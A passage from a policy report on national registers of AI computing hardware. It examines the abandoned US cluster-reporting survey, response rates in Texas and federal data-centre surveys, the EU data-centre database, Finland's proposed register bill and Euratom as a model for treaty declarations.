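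The Bureau did not quickly withdraw the draft either. In September 2025 the draft was still listed at the "final rule stage" on the Bureau's official agenda, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). This is weak evidence that the Bureau meant to adopt it, since the same part of the agenda included a plan to rescind another Biden rule, and agencies can leave dormant projects on such lists for years. A February 2026 copy of an online tracker's entry for the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) shows no final rule. The Bureau submitted a newer agenda in July 2026. MLex's short summary, *US Commerce hints at copper inclusions process, AI export control plan* (2026), highlights a plan for AI export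 controls and does not mention cluster reports, but it covers only a few items. It is unclear whether the Bureau has since formally abandoned the draft.

It is also unclear what the Bureau did with the survey answers. Neither of Trump's orders requires it to keep, use or destroy them. The Defense Production Act makes the answers confidential, and that protection did not end when Biden's order was revoked. If the Bureau still has the answers, they could help officials trace older chips, but they describe the industry in early 2024 and omit every cluster built since.

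Other American measures collect, or would collect, related information, but they do not replace the repealed duty. A January 2025 rule introduced reporting on certain higher-risk customers in the chip industry, and Export Compliance Daily found a plan to finalise that rule in the same agenda. These reports can help officials follow the chip trade, but they do not record which clusters are running in the United States. The 2026 Senate bill on data centres' water and energy use would identify some large sites but not count their AI chips.

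### Did cluster reporting work?

Ansari concludes that Biden's order showed governments can administer reporting duties based on computing power, and that reporting by cloud providers is feasible. But Ansari adds that nobody had tested whether the reports would be accurate and complete if companies tried to evade the rules.

The survey partly supports this reading. The Bureau found a usable legal power and put mandatory questions to the industry within three months, and at least some companies answered. A larger government office might manage the same for a few dozen well-known owners of AI chips. The Bureau's estimate of the time companies would spend on the paperwork is also encouraging, although it was a forecast and not a measurement.

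There is much less evidence for reporting by cloud providers. Mintz records that the Commerce Department published its draft rule on their foreign customers on 29 January 2024, but publishing a draft achieves much less than getting accurate reports from providers every month. Biden also used different legal powers for this part of the order, namely emergency economic powers that concern foreign threats.

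The survey of model developers produced information, but for clusters the episode showed little more than that a president can order companies to report. The quarterly reports never began, and the one survey went to companies chosen for their models. There is no public count of the clusters those companies reported, and no sign that the Bureau checked any answer by using its power to inspect premises.

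The threshold also made the test easier. A cluster of 100,000 H100s costs billions of dollars, so its owner is likely to be a company that officials already know, and they could write to every plausible owner individually. A national declaration with a threshold of 1,000 or 100 chips would depend on replies from firms that officials had never heard of, and the American experience provides no evidence of how many of those firms would report.

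Even if the Bureau disclosed only how many companies it surveyed and how many reported a cluster, researchers could compare those totals with independent estimates of who owned large clusters in early 2024. A close match would support Ansari's view for the largest owners. If the survey missed several clusters visible in satellite images, that would suggest that even a short list of rich, well-known companies needs checking.

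### What a statute would have added

In the Defense Production Act, Congress had already given the President the power to demand these reports, but it had not required anyone to use that power. Biden chose to use it, so Trump could reverse the decision with one line in a list. A statute ordering the Commerce Department to maintain a register of AI clusters would have stayed in force until Congress repealed it or a court struck it down.

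A finished regulation would have fallen somewhere between the two. One example is the Bureau's AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced AI chips and the weights of the most capable models. According to the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, the rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump's inauguration. His administration decided not to enforce it, but the law firm Pillsbury advised companies that it was still legally in effect. Pillsbury also reported the GAO's finding that a blanket decision not to enforce a regulation can count as a new rule. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress, which can reject them.

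If the Bureau had finalised the cluster rule before the inauguration, revoking Biden's order would probably not have repealed the rule the same day. Companies would have had reason to keep reporting until the Bureau rescinded the rule or announced that it would not enforce it. But the AI Diffusion Rule shows how little protection this gives, since a company that knows the regulator will not pursue it has little reason to spend 333 hours on a form.

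A statute can be neglected in the same way. An administration that disliked the register could leave its posts vacant or ask companies for nothing beyond the legal minimum, and Congress could fail to fund it. This neglect would be easier to notice if the law fixed a reporting date, required the department to publish its response rate each year, and gave the register its own budget. Members of Congress could then see that reports had stopped arriving and call the Secretary to explain.

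A statute is also preferable because it could state the register's purpose directly. Under the Defense Production Act, the Bureau had to justify its questions by the needs of the defence industry. Congress could say that the register exists to establish how much AI computing hardware is in the country, and authorise its use in a declaration to a treaty body. It could also apply the duty to every cluster on American territory, including those of foreign companies that the Bureau's draft would have missed, and require owners to report sales and closures.

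Legislation would almost certainly have taken longer than the 88 days between Biden's order and the survey, and it might have fixed a threshold in law that soon became outdated. Congress could avoid both problems by letting the department start with an interim threshold, as Biden did, and change it later by regulation. In the meantime, officials could use the Defense Production Act to survey the largest owners so that the register would not start empty.

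The difference would matter more to other governments than it does at home. Suppose the United States had joined an agreement in 2024 and based its declaration on Biden's order. By February 2025 it would still have had the treaty obligation, but no instruction to collect new reports from the companies that owned the chips. Its next declaration would have repeated old figures or relied on voluntary answers, and a rival could not have told whether American officials were hiding new clusters or had stopped asking about them.

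## Response rates in US data-centre surveys

The Bureau of Industry and Security never said how many companies answered its 2024 survey, so the best American evidence on whether operators reply to officials comes from surveys of water and electricity use. In Texas, 17 per cent of data centres answered a legally required survey, while 95 per cent of the projects asked answered a later one. A government planning a compute registry needs to know why the response rates differed, because it would be writing to many of the same companies.

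### Three surveys in Texas

The Texas Water Development Board (TWDB), which plans the state's water supply, surveys cities and large industrial users every year. Anyone who receives the survey letter must by law return the form by 1 March, according to TWDB's *Water Use Survey*. KSAT's *Despite tough talk from Abbott and Paxton* (2026) reports that the board targets operating sites that use more than 10 million gallons a year. Ignoring the survey is a misdemeanour with a maximum fine of $500.

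In June 2026, a board official told Texas legislators that only 17 per cent of data centres had answered the latest water-use survey, according to Marfa Public Radio's *Texas asked data centers to report their water use*. The response rate was 100 per cent in 2020, when the board surveyed a single data centre. The board then found many more, and surveyed 22 in 2023 and 341 in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Data Center Boom Spurs Push for Transparency on Water Use*. In 2024, it sent about 70 surveys and got 18 replies, or 26 per cent, according to KSST Radio's *Data Center Water Use in Texas Remains Unclear Amid Limited Reporting* (2025).

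Seventeen per cent of 341 is about 58 replies, so the number of replies roughly tripled after 2024 even though the response rate fell. A registry office can expect the same pattern when it starts looking harder for sites. The response rate measures only the share of companies on the mailing list that replied, so an office that writes to ten well-known companies can get 100 per cent while missing most of the country's data centres. KSST Radio reported that Texas had no comprehensive list of its data centres and that estimates ranged from 350 to 400. The 18 replies therefore covered only about one data centre in twenty.

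By October 2026, KSAT was reporting a higher response rate of about 30 per cent of 329 data centres, or roughly 99 replies. Some operators said they had never received the survey. The Data Center Coalition, which represents many of them, said it had worked with the board to resolve "significant contact information and data discrepancies".

The state's Public Utility Commission, which regulates electricity, ran a separate survey in 2026 because legislators had called for one in the state budget. Answering was voluntary. The commission asked about water use, cooling, electricity demand and on-site power, and 28 companies replied for 92 facilities. Legislators and reporters compared the 92 with the state's 341 data centres and concluded that under a third had responded.

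That comparison gives 27 per cent, but this is not a true response rate because the 341 were data centres on the water board's list, while the 92 included cryptocurrency mines and sites at various stages of development. Martinez (2026), in *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use*, adds that it was unclear how many surveys the commission had sent. If it had asked about 150 facilities, the rate would be 61 per cent, and if 600, 15 per cent. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the voluntary survey had a higher or lower response rate than the compulsory one.

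The third exercise began on 3 August 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking to connect to Texas's main electricity grid. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the grid, responded by pausing approvals to switch on data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more, according to its *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026). Abbott's directive, which Pillsbury has published, required officials to deny any project that failed to comply with the audit.

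ERCOT surveyed 461 projects, of which 247 had requested at least 75 megawatts and 214 between 25 and 75, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*. The final questionnaire had more than 250 questions, including a section on who owned and controlled the project, and developers had to confirm that their answers were accurate. They had until 12 October to respond, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* reports that ERCOT later announced a response rate of 95 per cent.

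| Survey | Who was asked | Consequence of not answering | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water board, 2025 | 341 data centres (329 in a later count) | Fine of up to $500; no new or renewed water permits | About 58, later about 99 | 17%, later 30% |
| Utility commission, 2026 | Unknown number of data centres and cryptocurrency mines | None | 92 facilities | Unknown |
| Governor's audit, 2026 | 461 projects seeking a grid connection | Refusal of the connection | About 438 | 95% |

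### Was it the grid connection?

The obvious explanation for the 95 per cent response rate is that ERCOT could refuse to connect anyone who did not answer. Most data centres are worth little without grid power, so their developers had far more to lose than $500. The length of the form supports this explanation, because developers completed more than 250 questions, while most operators ignored a water survey that asked mainly for volumes and sources. The energy specialist Ed Hirs had expected developers to find some of ERCOT's questions "very, very intrusive".

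But ERCOT also wrote to a different group of companies. Every project in the audit had applied to ERCOT for power, so ERCOT presumably had a contact at each one whose job was to deal with it. The water board mailed letters to operating sites, using a list that contained errors.

Lost letters alone probably don't account for the gap. Suppose the operators who received the water survey were as willing to answer as the audited developers, so that 95 per cent replied. A response rate of 30 per cent would then mean that about two-thirds of the letters never reached the right person. At 17 per cent, the share would be more than four-fifths. Nobody has published the number of wrong addresses, but these proportions seem too high for a survey that operators were legally required to answer every year.

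Publicity and follow-up may also have raised the response rate. The audit was a major political issue in an election year, and at least 43 companies building data centres publicly supported Abbott's approach, according to KSAT's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). KERA News reports that ERCOT planned to track responses on dashboards, update the commission over the following months and publish a "report card" on deficient answers.

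The water survey got plenty of publicity too. Legislators criticised the low response in June, and in September Abbott ordered the board to penalise companies that had not replied, according to Post-Register's *Abbott directs TWDB to penalize reporting failures* (2026). Yet the response rate was still about 30 per cent in mid-October. The comparison is imperfect because most of this attention came after the survey's March deadline, when some companies may have seen little point in replying.

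The pause ERCOT announced on 3 August covered only projects of 75 megawatts or more, so the medium-sized projects offer a partial test of whether the pause prompted developers to reply. If 95 per cent of the 461 projects answered, about 23 did not. Even if all 23 were medium-sized, 191 of the 214 medium-sized projects answered, or 89 per cent. Most developers of these projects therefore replied even though their own approvals were not on hold. They may have feared a later refusal, since Abbott's September order repeated that any project that failed to complete the audit "must be denied interconnection". But the result also fits a simpler explanation, that ERCOT knew whom to contact and kept asking.

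Environmental permits were also at stake. On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to halt all permits for data centres until the audit was finished. The freeze was incomplete. Texas Public Radio's *TCEQ suspends stormwater approvals, other data center-related reviews appear unchanged* (2026) reports that the non-profit FracTracker Alliance counted 35 actions the regulator took after the letter to advance data-centre projects. Some came from an automated system that had been left running. But a developer filling in the survey in early October could not have counted on getting permits despite the freeze.

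Control over grid connection was probably the main reason for the high response, but ERCOT also had a better contact list, and the Texas figures don't show how much each contributed. The water board's next survey, due on 1 March 2027, should help settle this. The board will again write to operating sites, this time with corrected addresses and a more serious threat of prosecution, but with no grid connection at stake. A response rate near 90 per cent would suggest that good addresses and ordinary enforcement are enough. If the rate stays near 30 per cent, the case for tying reports to something companies need will be much stronger.

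### Reaching data centres that are already running

The $500 fine is less than 2 per cent of the cost of one H100, and companies were unlikely to have to pay it. KSAT reports that the water board cannot prosecute and that it historically waited for local law enforcement to ask for the names of companies that had not replied. State officials did not know whether any data centre had ever paid a fine.

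Abbott has since told the board to send those names to local prosecutors itself. The state attorney general has written to 156 data centres, according to FOX 7 Austin's *156 Texas data centers warned to comply with water use reporting requirements*. But he generally cannot bring such a case unless a local prosecutor asks him to.

The other penalties for ignoring the water survey are badly timed or irrelevant to data centres. The state can refuse a company new or renewed permits, but a running data centre already has the permits it needs and may not have to renew them for years. The environmental regulator told KSAT that it cannot revoke an existing permit for failure to return the survey. Companies that don't reply also lose access to state water funding, but data centres are generally not eligible for it.

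The governor's audit had the opposite weakness, because it gave officials leverage only over projects waiting to connect. The pause did not apply to approved sites already under construction, sites generating their own power, or parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). An operator that replaces ordinary servers with AI chips within its existing power limit would not need a new connection either.

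A compute registry could require a first report before connection, then make yearly reports a condition of keeping the contract. Officials would rarely want to enforce that condition by cutting off a working data centre, since banks and hospitals may depend on it. For routine lateness, they would need milder measures, such as refusing extra power until the company reports or charging a daily fine that rises with the site's capacity. Texas senators have discussed requiring survey responses before a site gets connected to water, according to Inside Climate News' *There’s No Comprehensive Mailing List for All Texas Data Center Operators*.

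Strong leverage may make developers answer promptly but not accurately. A developer afraid of losing its grid connection has a reason to complete the survey, but also to understate its water use or hide an unpopular owner. ERCOT separately asked for leases, property deeds and permits to check that the largest projects were ready to build. Such documents can expose a fictitious project, but they can't confirm how many chips a real project's owner will install.

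### The federal government's energy surveys

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, has been trying to survey data centres for several years. It cannot withhold grid connections from facilities that do not respond. In an early pilot, which it reported on in 2021, the EIA approached 50 facilities and received nine responses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). This 18 per cent response rate is almost the same as the Texas water board's first figure for 2025.

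On 26 January 2024, the day the Bureau of Industry and Security sent out its AI survey, EIA received emergency approval for a compulsory-style monthly survey of cryptocurrency miners. Cryptocurrency mines are specialised data centres, and EIA estimated that they used as much as 2.3 per cent of US electricity. It expected 82 companies to spend half an hour on each monthly return, or 492 hours a year in total, according to the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Proposed Extension* (2024).

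The emergency approval let EIA start without the usual public comment period. Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use* recounts that two mining companies sued, claiming that the survey was rushed and invasive, and that EIA halted it. Under a settlement in March 2024, EIA agreed to destroy the answers it had received and to seek public comment before trying again. A government that skips consultation to fill its registry quickly could therefore end up with less information than if it had waited.

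EIA moved more slowly the next time, launching three voluntary pilots in March 2026, with online questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. EIA (2026) announced that it had identified 196 companies running data centres in those areas and planned to ask each about at least one site. It has not said how many took part. Voltgrid News had found no published results by late November (*EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey*, 2026).

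In April, EIA told Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley that it planned a mandatory survey, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The senators had argued that a 1974 law already allowed EIA to demand data from major energy users. On 27 November, EIA proposed the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey (Form EIA-872), which would cover every American data centre designed for at least 1 megawatt of IT power. Voltgrid News reports that EIA expects 1,400 respondents to spend 12,200 hours a year on it, or about 8.7 hours each.

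EIA told the senators that the survey would be mandatory, but the notice proposing it does not state whether companies would have to answer, and it does not list the questions. The form still needs an approval number from the White House budget office. The public can comment until 26 January 2027.

If 95 per cent of the 1,400 prospective respondents answered, EIA would have 1,330 returns. At the 18 per cent response rate of its early pilot, it would have about 250. EIA could still estimate national electricity use from a modest sample if the companies that replied resembled those that didn't. A state could not compile a declaration this way, because inspectors need the address of each site and an estimate does not provide it.

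The survey would also be too slow for the 90-day updates in the draft treaty on superintelligence. EIA plans to collect each year's data in the following year, so a cluster installed in February 2027 would not appear until the 2028 survey.

### Reporting proposals at 50 megawatts

When data-centre operators don't answer surveys, officials can ask their electricity suppliers instead. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity markets, has approved a requirement for utilities to list customers of 50 megawatts or more in a large-load registry, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). The article, from a Taiwanese business news service, draws on a report by the legal publisher JD Supra. It links the requirement to PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, but does not make clear whether utilities elsewhere must comply.

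The same article reports that Congress passed a bill on 1 December 2026 that would make EIA add computing sites to Form EIA-861, an existing form for electricity companies. Both reports are second-hand, so a government should check them against the official documents before relying on either measure. If they are accurate, utilities would supply information about data centres whose operators ignored every questionnaire, but would miss sites that generate all their own power.

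Another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026 (H.R. 9183), specifically targets AI. It would require operators to report every year to the Environmental Protection Agency if their facility, or a connected group of facilities, exceeded 50 megawatts and housed equipment for training or running AI models. The bill has not passed, and a 2024 version would only have set up a voluntary system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

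Enforcement under the bill would be slow. If an operator failed to report, the agency would first have to seek corrective action, and it could impose a penalty only once the report was six months late. The bill would base the penalty on the site's size and the length of the delay, which is more sensible than a flat $500, but it sets no amount. It also provides no extra money for the agency to run the system.

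At 1.3 kilowatts per H100, a limit of 50 megawatts of IT power would exempt clusters of up to about 38,000 chips. EIA's limit of 1 megawatt would exempt clusters of up to about 770 chips, so even the EIA survey would leave out many clusters that the draft treaty covers.

### What officials could learn about chips

Water use is a poor guide to where AI chips are. A large cluster with air cooling or a closed-loop system, which reuses its water, may fall below the board's 10-million-gallon limit, while an older data centre with ordinary servers may exceed it. The board doesn't ask about cooling technology, so officials can't correct for the difference. The problem will probably get worse because, according to Martinez, Google has committed to air-cooled, closed-loop systems for its new data centres.

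ERCOT's audit collected more useful facts, including each project's location, power request and owners, but mostly for projects that are still planned. Requests from the first group of large projects ERCOT is considering for connection total 191.8 gigawatts, roughly double the state's record demand, and both ERCOT and data-centre companies expect many of the projects in its wider queue never to be built. The responses would help officials decide where to look for chips in two or three years, but would add almost nothing to a declaration of the computing capacity Texas has now.

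Form EIA-872 could give a national authority something close to a list of existing data centres above 1 megawatt, with a measure of the IT power at each. IT power alone does not show how many AI chips a site has, since a 20-megawatt site could hold about 15,000 H100s or none.

Electricity use might narrow the range, because AI training keeps chips busy for long periods. The Congressional Research Service cites a test in which eight chips training a model ran at an average of 93 per cent of capacity. A site that draws nearly its full power all year is therefore more likely to be training AI than one whose demand rises and falls with office hours, though it could also be a cryptocurrency mine, since those run around the clock too.

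EIA's 2026 pilots included questions on "server metrics", which might cover the number or type of servers, but it is unclear whether the annual survey will include these questions. EIA plans to publish only totals, under a confidentiality law that may prevent it from giving individual answers to a treaty office.

None of these surveys would reliably identify who owns the chips. In the earlier example, they would all go to Alder, the operator, rather than Birch, the chip owner. Alder could truthfully report its water use, electricity use and shareholders without mentioning Birch. EIA could fix this while its form is still a draft by asking each operator how many AI chips are on site, which models they are and who owns them.

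## Data-centre registers in Europe

The European Union already has something close to the survey that the US Energy Information Administration is still designing. Since 2024, operators of all but the smaller data centres have had to report annually to a European database. The form covers energy and water, and officials could not use it to work out how many AI chips a country has. Finland's government has proposed a broader register that would list data centres before construction and record who controls them.

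### The European database

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, which each member state must write into its own law, requires operators to report on any data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, enough for about 385 H100s. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details. The directive exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection, so a state would have to count military clusters separately.

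The first reports were due by 15 September 2024, and later ones are due every 15 May. Operators use their country's own reporting scheme if it has one, and otherwise report directly to the European database. According to EUDCA, the European data-centre industry's association, the first deadline applied even in countries that had not yet passed the necessary law. The Finnish Government, for example, intended the law giving its Energy Authority new inspection powers to take effect on 30 December 2024, more than three months after the first reports were due.

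Each report covers the previous calendar year. A cluster that starts up in January 2026 need not appear until 15 May 2027.

Operators give the data centre's name, municipality and opening date, along with contact details for its owner and operator. They also report its floor area, installed IT power, water use, waste heat, renewable energy and data traffic. They report electricity use separately for the whole site and for the computing equipment.

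The second electricity figure can help officials identify possible AI training. Alder, the operator in the earlier example, supplies 6.5 megawatts to its hall. Equipment running at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year would use about 57 gigawatt-hours. If Alder reports 50 gigawatt-hours, its equipment averaged 88 per cent of maximum power, which suggests either AI training or cryptocurrency mining.

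Installed IT power is less reliable as a guide to the number of chips, because operators whose capacity changed during the year report a weighted average. Suppose Birch, the chip owner, adds another 5,000 H100s to Alder's hall on 1 October and IT power doubles to 13 megawatts. Alder would correctly report

(9 × 6.5 + 3 × 13) ÷ 12 ≈ 8.1 MW.

Officials who divided this figure by 1.3 kilowatts per chip would estimate about 6,250 chips in a hall that holds 10,000. They could also overestimate, because an operator that cannot determine its installed power may instead report the maximum load the building can support, which makes a half-empty hall look full. Operators must say which measure they used, so officials can at least correct for this.

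### What the European form leaves out

The form has no question about the number or type of AI chips. The closest measure is server capacity, which operators calculate from SERT, a standard test of how much work a server does for the electricity it uses. The European Commission lets operators estimate the SERT score from a table of CPUs, the general-purpose processors that every server contains. Two servers with the same CPU could therefore get the same score even if one also contained eight H100 AI chips.

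Server capacity figures can also omit older equipment, because operators need not count servers installed before the regulation took effect, which EUDCA dates to 6 June 2024. A company that filled a hall with H100s in 2023 could leave them all out of its server capacity, though their electricity use would still count.

The regulation also does not require operators to name their tenants. Alder runs what the regulation calls a colocation data centre, where customers install and manage their own servers, and Birch is one of those customers. Alder must name the building's owner but does not have to name Birch. It may even collect its tenants' figures through an anonymous internal system, in which case it might not know which tenant supplied which number.

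Officials also could not use the form to identify a cluster spread over several sites, because operators report separately for each location and for each data centre on a campus. The traffic questions cover total bandwidth and the amount of data sent and received, but not where the data went.

### Estimating how many should have reported

The Commission publishes the number of reporting data centres in each country, their sizes and their combined IT power. Calculating the reporting rate also requires an estimate of how many data centres should have reported.

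The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), written by the consultancy EY and two research institutes, compares the number of data centres reported in each country with an estimate. Its baseline figures come from trade directories, industry publications and academic work. One source was Data Center Map, a worldwide directory of companies that sell colocation, cloud or connectivity services. Operators supply most of its entries. A bank that runs a data centre only for its own use has little reason to advertise there, although the EU reporting duty applies to it.

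Using a directory as the baseline can make the European database's coverage look too low or too high. If the directory lists 100 data centres in a country and the database contains 40, all above the 500-kilowatt reporting threshold, coverage appears to be 40 per cent. If only 50 of the listed sites are large enough to have to report, coverage is actually 80 per cent. But if companies also run 50 large private data centres that the directory omits, coverage falls back to 40 per cent.

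The number of reports also needs checking. The published size categories start at 100 kilowatts, well below the EU threshold for mandatory reporting. A country where many small sites report voluntarily could therefore appear to have good coverage even if some of its largest sites do not report.

Even a complete list can contain poor data. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* reports that many operators lacked sufficient or accurate figures in the first round, citing Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, which helped to prepare the Commission's assessment. This was partly because the regulation was lenient at first. Operators that could not measure their electricity or water use for technical reasons could leave those figures out if they explained why. IT power, the most useful figure for a compute registry, was compulsory from the start.

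### National registers in Germany and Finland

EUDCA notes that member states may add questions, extend the duty to more companies or run their own reporting platform. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 set up a national register with a threshold of 300 kilowatts of connected electrical capacity, lower than the EU's. A 300-kilowatt site could power at most about 230 H100s. The lower threshold gives German officials a fuller list, but German totals therefore include smaller sites that are missing from totals in countries using the EU threshold. Combining these totals consistently would require removing the smaller German sites or estimating the missing ones elsewhere.

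Finland's bill, HE 282/2026, is the most complete current design for a national register. The government sent it to parliament on 29 October 2026, and the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Finland Proposes New Data Center Register* (2026) still described it as a proposal on 1 December. If parliament passes it as planned, it will take effect on 1 April 2027, and existing data centres and those with a grid contract will have until 30 June to register.

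The minister for economic affairs, Sakari Puisto, said that Finland needs better information about planned data centres to judge their effect on the electricity system and on prices, according to Dawn.fi's *Hallitus esittää datakeskusrekisterin perustamista*. The government's reasons for the register have little to do with AI policy. Finland has about 450 megawatts of data-centre capacity now, and a study for the industry expects between 1,953 and 3,368 megawatts by 2030, according to Helsinki Times' *Data centres set to consume nearly a fifth of Finland's electricity* (2026). If that forecast is right, most of Finland's 2030 capacity does not exist yet, and a register that starts in 2027 could record it from the beginning.

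The threshold is the same as the EU's, but the bill applies it to planned as well as existing equipment. Officials would count all buildings in the same project together, including known extensions, so a developer could not stay below the threshold by dividing a campus into halls of 400 kilowatts.

Operators would have to notify the register within 30 days of signing a grid connection contract, or before construction begins if that is sooner. For example, an operator that signed a contract on 1 September and planned to start construction on 20 September would have to report before 20 September. If a project had no operator yet, the owner would report.

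An earlier draft would have required the report after the investment decision, according to Mondaq, a legal news service. The grid contract is a better trigger because it is dated and the other party has a copy, whereas a company can argue about when it made an internal decision. Requiring a signed contract also excludes most of the speculative enquiries described earlier.

Legal 500's *Data Centre Register Proposal* (2026) says operators would have to report a data centre's location, intended use, timetable, capacity, water and electricity consumption, backup power and five-year forecast of electricity demand. They would also have to state who controls it, from which countries staff maintain it or administer it remotely, and whether any non-EU country's law could oblige them to disclose information.

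These questions about control would be useful in an international declaration. The 2024 American draft rule would have covered the foreign branches of American companies, so a US company's cluster in Finland could have appeared in both countries' registers. If both governments recorded the cluster's location and controlling company, they could find the overlap and agree to count it only in Finland. The answers would also show which sites people could operate from abroad.

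The bill would give companies 30 days to report that a data centre had opened, closed or suspended work. They would generally have to announce major changes in size beforehand, though some changes in IT power are exempt. They would have 60 days to report a change of owner, operator or controlling company, so a sale on 1 March might not appear in the register until 30 April. That is much quicker than the European database, but still too slow for a treaty that requires 14 days' notice of chip transfers.

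| | European database | Finnish bill |
|---|---|---|
| First report | By 15 May after the first calendar year of operation | Within 30 days of the grid contract and before construction |
| Updates | Once a year | 30 or 60 days after most changes, in advance for many changes in size |
| Who is behind the site | Owner and operator | Owner, operator, controlling companies and countries of remote administration |
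| Chip numbers and types | No question | None among the questions that the law firms list |
| Owners of the chips inside | No question | None among the questions that the law firms list |

The last two rows show the bill's main weakness for this purpose. Parliament could fix it by requiring the operator to list the owners of equipment above a certain size and how many AI chips each has installed. The operator could not supply all of that before construction, but could when it reported that the site had opened.

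### Enforcing the Finnish register

The National Emergency Supply Agency, which prepares Finland for disruptions to essential supplies, would keep the register. It was due to become a full state authority in April 2026, with its running costs in the state budget, according to the Finnish Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Huoltovarmuuden turvaamista vahvistetaan uudistetulla lainsäädännöllä* (2026).

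Under the draft screening law, the agency would also make the first decision on permits for foreign investors, according to Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Hallitus ajaa datakeskushankkeita valvottaviksi*. The Finnish security service told reporters that China and Russia have several reasons to want stakes in Finnish data centres, including illegal cyber espionage. The agency could then compare an investor's permit application with what the operator reported to the register.

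The agency's powers to enforce the register would be mild. If an operator failed to report, the agency could order it to do so by a certain date and set a conditional fine, which the operator would pay only if it disobeyed. Hannes Snellman points out that failing to report would not automatically lead to a fine. A company could therefore safely wait for the agency to contact it, and the agency can contact only companies it knows about. An automatic fine for late reports would give unknown companies a reason to come forward.

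The agency could not inspect a data centre, stop a project or attach conditions to it. It would also lack the leverage that produced the 95 per cent response rate in Texas, because the duty to report begins after the grid contract. The Finnish government could gain some of that leverage, and still keep its promise not to create a permit, by having the grid company ask for proof of registration before it switches on the power. Every honest developer could provide that proof in a day.

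Two other features may help. The Energy Authority's inspection powers under the 2024 legislation cover much of the same information, so officials could compare the two sets of reports and send inspectors where they differ. The cost is modest for owners of AI chips. The government estimates about €10,000 per notifier, while the chips in the smallest AI data centre covered, with 385 H100s, would cost about $12 million at the price the draft treaty assumes. If the fee applied to volunteers, it would deter a university with a small server room from registering.

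### The AI Act and the Commission's other plans

The EU's AI Act also requires information about computing power, but from companies that provide AI models. Providers of general-purpose models must document how much computing power they used in training and how long the training took, and give this documentation to the authorities on request. They must also notify the Commission when training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the law presumes that a model could pose risks to society as a whole.

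Officials could estimate the size of the cluster from the total number of operations and the training time. A model that took 10²⁵ operations and 30 days of continuous training needed an average of about 3.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. That would require 3,900 H100s running at full theoretical speed, or about 9,800 running at 40 per cent of it.

But the estimate does not show where the chips are or who owns them. The duty depends on where a company offers its model, so a model trained in Texas and sold in Europe is covered. A cluster in Finland that trained a model for use only in Asia might be missing. In the earlier example, Cedar would have to report if it sold its model in Europe, while Alder and Birch would have no duty under these rules. Officials also could not add up such estimates, because several companies may rent the same chips in turn.

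New energy rules are unlikely to fill the gap by themselves. The European Commission planned to adopt a package on data-centre efficiency in the second quarter of 2026, including a rating scheme and preparatory work on minimum standards. In draft annexes to the scheme, the European Commission (2026) proposed a label showing the data centre's name, type, operator and location, taken from information operators already report. The draft also grades water use from A to G. Such a label helps customers compare efficiency, and a count of AI chips would not fit that purpose well.

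The Commission planned to adopt the Cloud and AI Development Act at the same time, as part of its effort to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, which it announced in April 2025. Officials need a baseline to measure that growth, and the database's total of installed IT power is the obvious choice. But if they measure success in megawatts, they have no particular reason to ask what the power is used for.

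The revision of the 2024 reporting form is a better opportunity. It was already under discussion in December 2025, when the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) responded to it. The Commission would have to justify any new question under an energy law, as the US Bureau of Industry and Security had to justify its survey on defence grounds. It has a good argument for asking about the number and type of AI chips. The form already asks for server capacity, but that figure means little in an AI data centre if it leaves out the chips that use most of the electricity. Asking for the owners' names would be harder to justify on grounds of efficiency, so member states would probably have to add that question themselves.

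### Would the Union or its members declare?

If EU countries joined an agreement on AI chips, each could file its own declaration, or the Union could file one for all of them. The Commission can already see every report in the European database, while each member state can see only those from its own territory. The Commission could therefore add up Europe's installed IT power today without asking the 27 governments for figures.

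An EU-wide declaration would also suit the single market, because companies can move goods between member states without a customs declaration, and a national authority may not notice when chips leave or arrive. If 2,000 H100s left Germany on 20 December and reached Finland on 5 January, both countries could omit them from a count on 31 December. If the German owner filed late and the Finnish operator filed early, both countries could count them. A Union-wide register with serial numbers would show either error if companies reported the shipment.

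The EU has a precedent in Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Under its 1957 treaty, companies that hold civil nuclear material must account for it to the Commission, whose inspectors check the records and the material. Euratom and the member states without nuclear weapons also have an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, in force since 1977. Under this agreement, the Commission sends reports to the agency, which carries out its own checks.

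Euratom has shown for decades that a treaty body can accept a regional organisation's accounts for many countries. The arrangement also avoids disputes over responsibility, because the states remain bound alongside Euratom. If the European Union alone signed an agreement on AI chips and inspectors then found an undeclared data hall in one country, that country's government could blame the Commission. The Commission would have no police there to search for others.

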